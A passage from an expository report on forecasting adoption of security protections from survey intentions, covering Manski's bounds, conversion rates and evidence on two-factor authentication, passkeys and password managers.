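Wash and colleagues took their question about re-using passwords from this same scale, and the answers predicted little. Creating one password in an experiment is a single act, whereas the students' logs reflected years of accumulated accounts and habits. The scale may therefore help identify which people are more careful than others, but a high score does not guarantee careful behaviour every day.

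Researchers do not always check their questionnaires against behaviour. In *A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)*, Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong validated a six-question scale against people's own reports of their intentions and recent precautions. People may overstate both, so this is a weaker check than a comparison with recorded behaviour.

### Planning prompts for mobile payments

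Story, Smullen and colleagues (2020), in *From Intent to Action*, tried to help people act on their intentions to use mobile payments such as Apple Pay, which protect shoppers from tampered card terminals. The phone sends the shop a substitute card number and a code that works only once, so a thief who copies them gains little.

The researchers first interviewed 20 people who had not paid by phone in the past month. The interviewer described recent card thefts, explained how mobile payments prevent them and offered help with setting one up. Participants could then fill in a plan naming the places where they would pay by phone in the coming week. Nineteen had already heard of mobile payments. By the second interview, 11 had a payment app set up and seven had used it, three of them at a place named in their plan. About five weeks after the first interview, three people said they had paid by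 phone in the past week. These are self-reports from a small, non-random sample, but they show how people drop out at each stage even after a personal demonstration.

The main experiment had 411 participants in three groups. One group received information, based on protection motivation theory, about the threat of card fraud and the protection that mobile payments offer. Another received the same information and also made a plan, while a control group received no information and made no plan. Participants who received only the information were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to use Apple Pay, and those who also made a plan were 3.9 times as likely.

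Information about consequences did not improve behaviour in the experiments on diet and exercise. It may have worked here because it corrected a mistaken belief. Earlier surveys had found that many Americans believed paying by phone was less secure than paying by card, whereas most people already know that exercise is healthy.

The evidence that making a plan helps is weaker. People who made one were 1.7 times as likely to use Apple Pay as people who received only the information, but a difference at least that large would arise about 8.5% of the time if planning had no effect (p = 0.085). In an exercise study that Story and colleagues cite, 91% of people who made a plan exercised in the following week, compared with 35% of those who received only motivational material. A gain of that size may not carry over to security tools.

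The ratios also do not show how many people would adopt Apple Pay. If 2% would have used it without encouragement, 2.4 and 3.9 times as many would be only about 5% and 8%.

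## How survey answers are turned into adoption forecasts

To forecast adoption of a protective technology from a survey, a planner has to convert the answers into an expected number of adopters. Market researchers have done this for decades with purchases. They typically ask how likely people are to buy a product in the coming months and offer five answers, from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a 1989 study in which 70% to 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly used such answers. Most conversion methods require records of what earlier respondents went on to do, although Manski's best-case bounds do not.

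### Best-case bounds

*The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) examines what yes-or-no answers can reveal about later behavior if people predict their own actions as well as possible. It assumes that each respondent knows their true chance of acting, given the information they have on the day of the survey, and gives the likelier answer. Someone with a 70% chance says yes and someone with a 30% chance says no. Neither can foresee later events that might affect whether they act, such as a broken phone or a busy month.

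Everyone who says yes then has at least a 50% chance of acting, so between half and all of them will act. Everyone who says no has at most a 50% chance, so between none and half of them will. Let p be the share who say yes. Adoption is lowest if half of the yes group and none of the no group act, which gives p/2. It is highest if all of the yes group and half of the no group act, which gives p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. Therefore:

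p/2 ≤ adoption ≤ (1 + p)/2

If 20% of respondents say yes, adoption will be between 10% and 60%, and if 90% say yes, it will be between 45% and 95%. The range is always 50 percentage points wide. Surveying more people does not narrow it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the share who say yes.

Manski checked the bounds against a survey of Americans from the high school class of 1972, who said in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974 and later reported what they had done. Several answers fit the bounds. Among men, 80% of those who expected to be working were working, as were 42% of those who did not expect to be. But only about 16% of the people who expected to take vocational courses took them, when at least 50% should have. Manski estimated that 17% of men expected to take such courses, so between 9% and 59% of men should have taken them,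 and about 5% did. Only 9% of the men who expected to be homemakers were, which also broke the bound. Most of the groups were large, so Manski thought chance was an unlikely explanation.

In a survey of women's plans for children, 66% of those who said in 1970 that they intended to have more children had done so by 1975, compared with 12% of those who did not intend to. Both figures fit the bounds, but only 41% of the women who said they intended to have their next child within two years did so. The women were better at predicting whether they would have a child than when. A survey that asks about installing a protection "in the next six months" also sets a deadline, so many people who answer yes may not install it in time.

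The health studies fall either outside the bounds or barely inside them. Among women who said they were willing to have a cervical screening test, 43% had one, which is below the bounds, although saying they were willing is weaker than predicting that they would go. In the 2023 meta-analysis of physical activity, 52.4% of intenders acted, which is just inside the bounds. But if they had judged their own chances perfectly, most of them must have had only a slightly better than even chance of exercising. More likely, many of them were too optimistic.

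*Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) gives three reasons why purchases differ from intentions. People misreport their intentions, their circumstances change, and even a sincere and stable intention does not always lead to a purchase. Manski's best case allows only for changed circumstances. Sun and Morwitz add that people often exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones, so p/2 may be well above actual adoption of a new protection.

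Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*, used a different model to derive bounds on the share of people who would buy, and the actual share fell within them in several data sets. However, many of the products were already on sale and familiar to buyers.

### When one event affects everyone

The bounds also depend on people's circumstances changing more or less independently. Individual accidents, such as a broken phone, average out over thousands of people. But the bounds can fail badly when there is an aggregate shock, the economists' term for an event that affects everyone at once.

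Suppose that 1,000 employees would use a login device only if their employer required it, and that each correctly puts the chance of this at 60%. All 1,000 say they will use it, so the bounds put adoption between 50% and 100%. If the employer requires the device, adoption is 100%. If not, adoption is zero, which is below the lower bound.

A changed default or a new mandate is an aggregate shock. If 20% of people say they would switch a protection on, the upper bound on adoption is 60%, but a phone maker that switches it on for everyone could quickly push adoption above 90%. Shocks can also lower adoption, as when an app store removes a tool or the tool's maker has a data breach.

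When adoption depends on an uncertain event, a forecaster can make a separate forecast for each possible outcome. For example, there might be a 25% chance that the protection will be on by default, in which case 90% of people will have it, and a 75% chance that it will stay opt-in, in which case 15% will. The weighted average is about 34%, which is far from the forecast in either case.

### Asking for a probability

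Yes/no questions also collect less information than respondents could give. For example, 60% of people in each of two towns might say they will install a tool. In the first town, those who say yes have a 95% chance of installing it and those who say no have a 45% chance, so 75% will. In the second, the chances are 55% and 5%, so 35% will. A yes/no survey gives the same result in both towns, but if it had asked people how likely they were to install the tool, the average answers would have been 75% and 35%. Manski shows that under the best-case assumptions, this average is the forecast and needs no bounds.

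The economist F. Thomas Juster had already tried such a question. His *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966) describes a card with 11 points, from 10 ("Certain, practically certain (99 in 100)") through 5 ("Fairly good possibility (5 in 10)") down to 0 ("No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)"). An earlier version had a number beside only the middle point, "50-50", and answers clustered there. The clustering disappeared when the odds were printed beside every point.

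In July 1964 interviewers showed the card to about 800 households that had just answered the US Census Bureau's ordinary survey of buying intentions, and in January 1965 they asked what the households had bought. Of 300 households that had reported no intention to buy a car, 32 bought one. Among the 180 that had put their chances at zero for every period on the card, 8 bought a car, or about 4%. Of the other 120 households, 24 bought one, or 20%. Using the scale to separate these groups would help in forecasting adoption of an unpopular protective technology, since most adopters may be people who said they did not intend to adopt it.

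The average answer was still too low. It implied that 12% of households would buy a car within six months, but 17% did, even though a strike had made new cars scarce. Surveys about protective technologies could well overestimate adoption instead, because people like to appear careful.

The results for household appliances were less satisfactory, and Juster was not sure why. One possibility is that a household with an 80% chance of buying one of four appliances answered "8 in 10" for each. Respondents could easily make the same mistake in security surveys that ask about a dozen precautions in a row.

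Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, recommend asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Predicting consumers' trial/adoption of new technology* recommends favouring measures of what people expect to do over measures of what they intend to do, because expectations change less over time and may predict behaviour better. People can expect to do something they don't plan to do, such as replacing a car that may break down.

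Manski also warns against confusing "Do you expect to install it?" with "Would you install it today?" Suppose someone thinks a tool has a 30% chance of running well on their phone, which they value at 10 points, and a 70% chance of being slow, which they value at −2. If they had to decide today, they would install it, because its average value is 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 points. But they expect to read reviews before deciding, and will probably learn from them that the tool is slow, so the correct answer to "Do you expect to install it?" is no. Surveys that ask "would you" questions measure how people judge the tool as described, which may differ from what they predict they will do.

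### Correcting answers with past behaviour

If a forecaster knows what earlier respondents did, the simplest correction is to subtract the previous survey's error. If the average stated chance of buying was 30% last year and 20% of respondents bought, the bias was 10 points, so an average of 35% this year gives a forecast of 25%. The method works if the bias is stable, but it can produce negative forecasts when few people buy. When one team of researchers applied it to surveys of car and house buyers, they had to reset some negative forecasts to zero.

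Conversion rates avoid negative forecasts. Juster writes the adoption rate x as

x = pr + (1 − p)s

where p is the share who say yes, r is the share of them who act, and s is the share of the others who act. In surveys of buying intentions the no group was usually so large that it made most of the purchases, and its purchase rate also changed most from year to year. Such surveys can therefore forecast badly even when r is stable.

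When a survey question offers five answers, each answer can have its own conversion rate. The rates and the two surveys in this table are invented. In both surveys, 60% of people chose one of the top two answers.

| Answer | Conversion rate | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Probably will | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Might or might not | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Probably will not | 8% | 10% | 10% |
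| Definitely will not | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast adoption | | 34% | 25% |

A new product has no earlier respondents whose answers can be compared with what they later did, so companies borrow the rates at which stated intentions turn into adoption from similar products or from industry norms. Jamieson and Bass described several of these norms in 1989. The accuracy of the forecast then depends on how closely the products resemble each other.

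### Do intentions improve on past sales?

A company could forecast sales of an established product without a survey by assuming that next year will be like this one. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, tested whether intentions give better forecasts. They used four data sets, three on cars and one on wireless phone subscriptions, in which researchers had asked people about their intentions and later asked the same people what they had bought. They made forecasts with four methods, including subtracting past bias and applying a conversion rate to each answer, and then averaged the four forecasts.

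In every data set, all four methods were more accurate than extrapolating past sales. The table gives the error of the averaged forecast as a percentage of the error from assuming no change.

| Data | Forecasts | Horizon | Error compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cars, 1978–87 | 10 | 14 months | 74% |
| US cars, 1961–65 | 4 | 12 months | 67% |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 3 | 6 months | 57% |
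| US wireless service, 1993–96 | 48 | 2 to 12 months | 59% to 74% |

Averaging the methods cut the error by about a third, but the errors were already small. Extrapolation missed the number of new wireless subscribers by 6% to 8%, and the averaged forecast missed it by 3% to 5%. Taking a survey about a new protection at face value can produce a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two or more. These results don't show how much the same methods would reduce that error, because all of them require past sales data.

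The only earlier comparison, by Lee, Elango and Schnaars in 1997, had found the opposite. Past sales of cars and houses gave better forecasts than the buying plans collected by the Conference Board, a US business research group. Armstrong and colleagues reanalysed those data with the only one of their own methods that the data allowed, and past sales still gave better forecasts. When they applied the 1997 method to their own data, intentions still gave better forecasts. The difference must therefore come from the data. The Conference Board's question allowed only three answers (yes, no or maybe), and it surveyed only about 3,000 households a month, few of which would buy a car or house within six months. It also did not ask the same households later what they had bought, so the sales figures came from elsewhere.

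Surveys about protective technologies usually ask a simple question once, as the Conference Board's do. If anyone measures adoption later, it is a company counting its own accounts. A planner who wants better forecasts would have to ask respondents for the probability that they will adopt, and get permission to link each answer to the respondent's later use.

The time between the question and the purchase also matters. Armstrong and colleagues expected intentions to help most over short periods because the wireless market was changing quickly. The gain over forecasts based on past sales was largest at six months, smaller at two months and smallest at 12. How a company sells the product can matter as well. *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* (Infosino, 1986) compared ratings that people gave a few weeks before a product's launch with what they bought afterwards,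 and found that promotion and distribution significantly affected sales.

Armstrong had earlier set out six conditions under which intentions should be useful. The event is important to the respondent, who has a plan, is able to carry it out, is unlikely to learn anything that changes it, makes the decision personally and reports it correctly. Buying a car meets most of these conditions, but installing a protection often fails several:

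- Few people care about a login setting as much as they care about a car, and someone who first hears of a tool from the questionnaire has no plan to install it.
- Respondents may be unable to act if their phone, bank or friends do not support the protection.
- One awkward login or one news story about a breach can change their minds.
- The person answering may not be the one who decides, because employers choose login systems and phone makers choose defaults.
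- People misreport even the precautions they already take.

Survey answers meet more of the six conditions for some protections than for others. An IT manager who has budgeted for security keys and will order them next quarter meets nearly all six, so the manager's answer should predict adoption better than the answers of the employees who will use the keys.

### How being surveyed changes behaviour

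Asking people about a behaviour can make them more likely to do it. In one experiment, 26% of students who had been asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not been asked. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 such comparisons and found a much smaller average effect (d = 0.24), which fell to 0.15 after a correction for publication bias. The average in field studies, which are closest to a real launch, was 0.17. By the bell-curve conversion used earlier for campaigns, an effect of 0.17 would raise adoption from 30% to about 36%, or from 10% to about 13%.

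Questions that asked people to predict their behaviour had a larger effect on it (0.29) than questions about intentions alone (0.12), though both the effect of intention questions and the difference between the two types could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the most informative wording for forecasters also changes behaviour the most. The effect was larger for easy and socially approved behaviour, which includes the use of many protections, and it shrank over time.

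Answering questions about adoption may make people more likely to adopt, so a company that calculates conversion rates from its survey panel may get rates that are too high for the general public. Some experiments found that the questions made people with a favourable attitude more likely to act and people with an unfavourable one less likely. If so, the conversion rate would be too high for people who say they intend to adopt (r) and too low for those who don't (s). A company can correct for this by leaving a random group of users out of the survey and comparing their logs with the panel's. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar for wireless service, using subscription figures from other households and from a company, and forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate than those based on past sales.

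### Stated prices

Some surveys ask how much people would pay for a protection instead of whether they would use it. People tend to name a higher amount when they don't have to pay it, which economists call hypothetical bias.

If people moderately overstate what they would pay, the adoption forecast can be far too high. Suppose 40% of people say they would pay at least $3 a month for an identity-theft monitor and 15% say they would pay at least $6. If everyone names twice what they would really pay, only the 15% who said $6 or more will buy at $3. The forecast of 40% is then more than two and a half times actual adoption.

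Most consumer protections are free but take time, and survey respondents who say they would spend ten minutes on one don't have to do so, just as those who offer $3 don't have to pay it. The students whose passwords got weaker when they had to create three had also stated their intentions before doing the work.

### A worked forecast

If 60% of people surveyed say they would install a free tool that checks whether a photo or video was made with AI, the best-case bounds put adoption between 30% and 80%. The 2023 meta-analysis of physical activity suggests conversion rates of 52.4% for people who say yes and about 14% for people who say no, so the forecast is 0.60 × 52.4% + 0.40 × 14%, or about 37%.

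The 37% is less exact than it looks because it depends on which conversion rates the forecaster borrows. The table applies the rates from this section to the same 60%.

| Source of the rates | Yes group who act | No group who act | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's expectations of working | 80% | 42% | 65% |
| Women's intentions to have more children | 66% | 12% | 44% |
| Intentions to be physically active | 52.4% | 14% | 37% |
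| Men's expectations of taking vocational courses | 16% | 3% | 11% |

Nothing in the survey shows which row applies to the tool. The vocational rates may fit the tool better than the exercise rates, because they concern a new step that people had to arrange for themselves. Exercise is also a precaution, but people know from experience what it involves, and many of those who intended to be active already were, whereas nobody has used the new tool. The vocational rates give a forecast of 11%, which is far below the lower bound because vocational courses were one of the cases where uptake fell below that bound.

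To choose between the rows, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is the adoption that similar technologies reached when companies offered them in a similar way. Suppose an earlier media-checking tool was also free and opt-in, 50% of people said they would install it, and 5% had done so a year later. Subtracting that 45-point error from the new survey's 60% gives 15%. Applying the earlier ratio of one installation for every ten yes answers gives 6%. The two corrections differ because the gap between answers and installations was so large, but both are less than half of 37%.

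Even this base rate comes from a single case, and it counts installations, not use. If the phone's manufacturer installs the new tool on every handset, the earlier tool is no longer comparable.

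## Two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. Large websites have offered it since about 2011, usually free and opt-in. By 2021 most American and British adults told pollsters they used it, but Facebook and Twitter found that fewer than one in twenty of their accounts had it turned on.

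### What enrolment involves

Before people can enrol, they have to know that 2FA exists. Sophos News (2016) described a survey of 526 Americans in which 64% of the people without 2FA had never seen information about it or a prompt to use it. People then have to find the setting, choose a method and link a phone to the account. On Facebook, a user clicks "Turn On" and then either enters a phone number to receive codes by text message or sets up an app that generates them. Many services also offer backup codes to print out in case the user loses the phone.

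People can give up at any of these steps. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory comparison of five methods in which 72 participants had more trouble setting up 2FA than using it, especially with one-time codes and with security keys, small devices that the user taps to log in. People can also have trouble after setup. A year after Brigham Young University made 2FA mandatory, half of the 4,275 survey respondents there said they had been unable to get into their account at least once.

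### Survey figures and platform figures

In 2021 Duo, a Cisco-owned maker of 2FA software, surveyed 1,039 American and British adults, according to Security Magazine's *Individuals use two-factor authentication, biometrics to protect information* (2021). The table compares the results, taken from Dark Reading's *Security Fears & Remote Work Drive Continued 2FA Adoption*, with figures from platforms' own records. Twitter's figure comes from X's *Account Security* and Facebook's from BusinessWorld's *Facebook expands protection program for high-risk accounts*. Golla and colleagues collected the other two platform figures.

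| What the figure counts | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Used 2FA at least once in 2021 | 79% | US and UK adults |
| Used 2FA regularly, 2021 | 72% | US and UK adults |
| Used 2FA on all applications, 2021 | Under a third | US and UK adults |
| 2FA switched on at Google, 2018 | Under 10% | Google users |
| 2FA switched on at Facebook, November 2021 | 4% | Monthly active users |
| 2FA switched on at Twitter, July–December 2021 | 2.6% | Active accounts |
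| 2FA switched on at Dropbox, 2016 | Under 1% | Dropbox users |

Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Someone whose bank texts them a code counts towards Duo's 79% even if they have never switched on 2FA anywhere else. Many of these people had no choice about using it. In Duo's survey, 79% of employed people used 2FA regularly, compared with 60% of unemployed people. Regular use was also higher in the UK (77%) than in the US (67%), which the researchers thought might reflect different regulations. A survey that includes people whose bank or employer requires 2FA is a poor guide to how many people will switch it on when a website makes it optional.

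Busse, Amft and colleagues (2019), in *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!*, asked 288 Americans and Germans about their use of 2FA on different kinds of account. They found that 85.7% said they used it on at least one account, about 65% for online banking, about 40% for email and about a quarter for social media. Reported use therefore depends heavily on which accounts the question covers, even if everyone answers accurately.

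A quarter is still far above the 2.6% to 4% that Twitter and Facebook measured. Busse and colleagues also surveyed 462 video game players in early 2018, and of the 200 or so who used Twitter, 39% said they had 2FA switched on there. Yet only 2.3% of active Twitter accounts had it in the second half of 2020, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). Both figures are for Twitter, so this gap cannot be explained by people reporting 2FA that they use on other sites.

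The sample explains some of the discrepancy. The researchers recruited players through social media and Reddit forums, mostly ones about games that promote 2FA, and 76% of the players were men. Some people also have several Twitter accounts and protect only one. Others may have misreported their use, for instance by mistaking a one-off code sent at sign-up for 2FA.

Separating these causes requires linking each answer to an account. If the players were five times as likely as the average Twitter user to have 2FA, about 12% of them had it, and the other 27 percentage points of reported use were errors. If they were 17 times as likely, there were no errors. Neither survey is enough to determine how much people misreport, because Duo's sample matched the census but its questions covered 2FA in general, while Busse and colleagues asked about particular services but did not have a representative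 sample.

### Students who said they would enrol

Two studies let students decide whether to use 2FA, unlike the laboratory experiment with login tokens. Both asked students about their intentions and checked a week later whether they were using it.

Ackerman (2017), in *Impediments to Adoption of Two-factor Authentication by Home End-Users*, showed 90 students at a private university in the American Midwest a video about online crime. The video recommended 2FA and showed how to turn it on for a Google account, which took about 90 seconds. The students then rated their intention to use 2FA within the next week on a seven-point scale. A week later, 28 of them (31%) said they had added it to at least one account. Ackerman gives percentages for each type of answer, from which the numbers of students can be calculated.

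| Intended to use 2FA within a week | Students | Added 2FA | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 53 | 22 | 42% |
| Neutral | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| Disagreed | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Total | 90 | 28 | 31% |

Among students who said they would adopt, 42% did, which is below the 50% minimum in Manski's best case. Total adoption still falls just inside the best-case bounds of about 29% to 79%, because six students adopted without having said they would. Applying the conversion rates from the meta-analysis of physical activity would have given a forecast of 37%, which is six percentage points too high but respectable for rates taken from such a different behavior.

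The conversion rate may be too low because Ackerman counted only students who added 2FA to another account. Students who already used 2FA could truthfully agree with the statement and do nothing new. The rate may also be inflated, because students reported their own adoption to the researcher who had shown them the video, and some may have exaggerated.

Most students already had a favourable opinion of 2FA after the video, with 87% agreeing that it was effective and 83% that it was easy to use. Expecting to be targeted by criminals made little difference to adoption. Of the students who expected it, 29% added 2FA, compared with 28% of those who doubted it. After a week, 54% of the students who had not added 2FA said they still intended to do so at some point, so a second survey would have counted them as future adopters again.

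Mattson, Aurigemma and Ren (2023), in *Positively Fearful*, recruited 180 students, also at a private university in the Midwest, none of whom had 2FA on their university email. Instead of relying on self-reports, they had the university's IT department confirm who switched it on. All the students watched a video about the threat and the protection, and for half of them it also included encouragement intended to make them feel hopeful and capable.

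| | Standard video | Video with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Average intention (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 4.95 |
| Switched on 2FA | 18 of 90 (20%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

The encouragement raised intentions by about 0.49 standard deviations. Adoption rose from 20% to 33%, an effect of about 0.41 by the bell-curve conversion used earlier for campaigns. Behaviour therefore changed almost as much as intentions did, whereas in the 47 experiments pooled by Webb and Sheeran it changed only about half as much. With 90 students in each group, however, the true gain in adoption could be from about 1 to 26 percentage points. *Positively Fearful* reports average intentions, not how many students said they intended to adopt it, so it gives no conversion rate to compare with Ackerman's 42%.

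In a separate qualitative study, *Close the Intention-Behavior Gap via Attitudes*, Mattson, Aurigemma and Ren (2023) concluded that people have to change their negative attitudes before the gap between intention and adoption starts to close. Ackerman's students reported few negative attitudes, yet more than half of those who said they would use 2FA did not add it.

### Prompts on Facebook

The students had agreed to take part, had watched a video and, in Mattson and colleagues' study, received extra course credit. Golla and colleagues instead tested people who were simply using Facebook. They showed prompts to US users without 2FA, an average of 622,419 per experiment, and recorded how many clicked "Turn On".

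In the first experiment, the researchers showed 697,212 people nine prompts, which paired each of three headlines with each of three explanations. One headline stressed what users could do ("You can increase your protection against account hacking"), another stressed the company's responsibility, and a neutral one mentioned only protection. One explanation described how 2FA works, another promised that it took "just a few minutes", and the third repeated its benefits.

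The headline about users' own protection raised the odds of a click by 33% compared with the neutral headline. Explaining that Facebook would ask for a code when someone logged in from an unfamiliar device raised them by 28%. The headline about the company's responsibility made no reliable difference. Neither did a sentence promising a quick set-up, although users often name time as a reason for not using 2FA. Golla and colleagues suggest that "a few minutes" may still have sounded like a lot.

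Three further experiments changed the design of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Increase in clicks |
|---|---|
| Adding the user's first name to the headline | 26.3% |
| Covering the news feed until the user responded | 22.1% |
| Adding a grey "Not Now" button beside the blue "Turn On" button | 11.1% |

These are relative increases on a very low rate, as only about one person in a hundred clicked with the neutral prompt. Combining the best headline with the best explanation would have produced fewer than two clicks per hundred people. In the experiment with names, the group sizes and the published test statistic imply that about 1.1% of people clicked when the prompt omitted their name and about 1.4% when it included it, roughly three more people per thousand. X likewise described the rise in 2FA on Twitter from 2.5% to 2.6% of active accounts as a 6.3% increase.

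Clicking also only started enrolment. Users then had to supply a phone number or set up an app, and some did not finish. Golla and colleagues do not report what share did. They report that clicks and actual adoption were strongly correlated (r = 0.744) and that every design that reliably raised clicks also raised enrolment. This is good evidence that the better prompts enrolled more people, but it does not show how many of the 1.4% of people who clicked went on to enrol.

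After 90 days, 95.2% of people who enrolled after a prompt still had 2FA switched on, about 8% higher than the rate among people who switched it on during the same period without a prompt. So on Facebook, most of the loss of potential 2FA users happens before enrolment, unlike with precautions that people have to repeat every day.

The experiments did not survey intentions, so they cannot give a conversion rate, but they do show why the rates from the student studies would mislead a platform. Between 20% and 33% of students adopted 2FA within a week, while a single prompt on Facebook drew clicks from 1% to 2% of people. None of the Facebook users had 2FA, and half had been on the site for 11 years or more, so they had also had longer to refuse it. A platform that has offered a protection for years has already enrolled the most willing people, so forecasts from a survey of the remaining users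 should use a lower conversion rate than forecasts from a survey at launch.

### Rewards in video games

Some games companies reward players for switching on 2FA and withdraw the reward if they switch it off. *Fortnite* gave players a dance for their characters, and *World of Warcraft* gave them extra storage space. Steam, a marketplace for games, used a penalty instead and delayed trades between players without 2FA for up to 15 days.

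Busse and colleagues wanted to compare adoption before and after companies introduced rewards for using two-factor authentication (2FA), but no company replied to their requests, so their evidence on rewards comes from players' own reports. Among players who used each service, about 84% reported using 2FA on *Guild Wars 2*, 76% on accounts with the games company Blizzard and 71% on Steam, all of which offered an incentive. The figures were 36% for the chat service Discord and 13% for Reddit.

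The rewards and the value of the accounts may both explain some of that difference. Players can spend hundreds of hours and a lot of money on a game, and thieves sell stolen accounts, whereas someone who loses a Reddit account may only have to open a new one. The researchers also recruited players from forums about *Guild Wars 2*, Blizzard and Steam, where the keenest players gather.

When asked why they used 2FA, 88.1% of the players named security, 21.9% named cosmetic rewards and 5% named in-game advantages. When asked to imagine a service that offered such an advantage, 51.3% said they would very likely turn on 2FA to get it. The figure was 39.2% for a cosmetic reward and 49.4% for avoiding the loss of a feature.

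The two sets of answers need not conflict, because few players may have been offered an advantage in a game. Players may also prefer to say that they acted for security rather than for a virtual dance. Without the companies' records, the 51.3% is an unverified intention, so a planner could not use it to estimate how many people a reward would enrol.

Rewards may also work less well outside games. In focus groups with 15 people, Busse and colleagues found that participants liked cosmetic rewards least and preferred small payments or improvements to the service.

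### Enrolment without a choice

In 2021 Facebook began to require 2FA for some accounts through Facebook Protect, a programme for people whom hackers were especially likely to target, such as journalists, human rights defenders and officials. Gleicher (2021) reports in *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* that in early tests the requirement, together with simpler enrolment and better customer support, brought adoption above 90% within a month. Users had 14 days to enrol after a notification, and after that Facebook asked them to enrol when they next logged in. By May 2022 the programme had enrolled more than 9 million people.

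Comparing 4% of all users with over 90% of those in the programme somewhat exaggerates the effect of the mandate, because the two groups differed beforehand. Of the first 1.5 million accounts in the global expansion, nearly 950,000 were new to 2FA, so more than a third apparently had it already. Even so, no prompt in the experiments had nearly as large an effect. Engadget's *Facebook will force users at risk of being hacked to enable two-factor* quotes Gleicher as saying that "well above 90%" of people enabled it before the deadline, which suggests that the prospect of a requirement was enough for most of them.

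Gleicher expected a small group not to enrol at once, including people who rarely use Facebook. The 90% figure does not show how many of them gave up their accounts instead of enrolling.

Other companies have used defaults and mandates. Google began enrolling users automatically in 2021, starting with accounts that already had a backup method such as a recovery phone number, but let them switch 2FA off again. In early 2022 it said it had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, made 2FA mandatory for people who contribute code, and reported that about 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled. In both cases, the company's decision about whom to include predicted adoption better than asking users about their intentions would have.

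Universities have required 2FA for years, so researchers can study whether people who have to use it in one place choose it elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon University introduced Duo, a 2FA system, as mandatory for employees and optional for students. *It's Not Actually That Horrible* (Colnago et al., 2018) examined login records and two surveys with more than 2,000 responses. Most people found Duo annoying but easy to use, and some later started using 2FA on other accounts.

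In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) found less sign that using 2FA at a university leads people to adopt it elsewhere. They analysed nine months of login records for 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all students, and surveyed 57. Approving a Duo login on the phone took an average of 7.8 seconds, and most respondents did so once or twice a day. These respondents too found Duo easy but annoying. Forty of the 57 (70%) said Duo had not motivated them to adopt 2FA on any accounts outside the university. Prapty and Tsudik conclude that people tolerate 2FA when they must use it but are not inclined to adopt it voluntarily.

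The answers to another question weaken that conclusion. Of the same 57 people, 38 said they used 2FA outside the university, so at least 21 of the 40 who said no must have been using it elsewhere. Some of them had probably started before Duo, so Duo couldn't have motivated them to start, and others may have had a bank that required it. At most 19 people, a third of the sample, had used Duo but had no 2FA elsewhere.

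The sample was also small, at 57 of the 800 people invited, and unusual, since most users of the system were studying computing. With so few answers, the true share saying no could plausibly be between about 58% and 82%. The two universities' results are compatible, since 17 people at Irvine did say that Duo had led them to adopt 2FA elsewhere. A planner could reasonably expect a mandate to lead some people to adopt 2FA voluntarily on other services, but should not count those who would have adopted it anyway.

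Mandatory use also causes failed logins. At Irvine, 4.35% of logins with a correct password failed at the Duo step, mostly because the request on the phone timed out. Adoption figures do not include these failures, so an account can count as protected while its owner is unable to log in.

### Passkeys

Passkeys remove much of the effort that 2FA adds because users have no password or code to type. Of the three figures given at the start (75% of adults, 36% of accounts and 26% of sign-ins), only the first is self-reported, and none measures interest in passkeys among people who haven't tried them.

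The last two figures show a further drop, from having a passkey to using it. If accounts with a passkey sign in as often as the others, their owners use the passkey for about 72% of sign-ins (26 divided by 36) and a password or another method for the rest. A service can require the second step of 2FA once a user has enrolled, but many services still accept a password from users who have a passkey. Counting those accounts as fully protected would overstate their protection, since a thief can still try the password.

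Even so, passkeys reached 36% of accounts at the nine companies within one to three years, far more than 2FA reached on Facebook or Twitter in about a decade. Companies can offer a passkey right after a successful login, when the user already has a suitable device in hand. Passkeys also make the next login faster, whereas 2FA makes it slower. A forecast of passkey adoption at these companies that used 2FA rates at Google, Facebook, Twitter and Dropbox as its base rate would therefore have been several times too low.

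## Password managers

Most accounts still depend on passwords, and people often choose weak ones and reuse them on several sites. A password manager stores passwords in encrypted form and fills them in at login. It can also generate a long random password for each account, so a thief who steals one cannot use it on the others.

### Two products with one name

Surveys use the term "password manager" for two different products. A separate manager, such as 1Password or LastPass, is an application that people have to find and install. They must then create a primary password that unlocks all the others, enter or import their existing passwords, and unlock the program regularly from then on. A built-in manager comes with a browser such as Chrome or with a phone's operating system. It offers to save the password when someone logs in to a website, and accepting takes one tap. People can use a built-in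 manager for years without thinking of it as a password manager.

Surveys can misclassify people who use password managers as non-users. For *‘The more accounts I use, the less I have to think’*, Arias Cabarcos and Mayer looked in 2023 for people who had never used one. Of 336 people screened in Germany, 87 said they did not use a password manager. Sixty-two people went on to a more detailed questionnaire, and 25 of them turned out to be users, mostly because they stored passwords in a browser.

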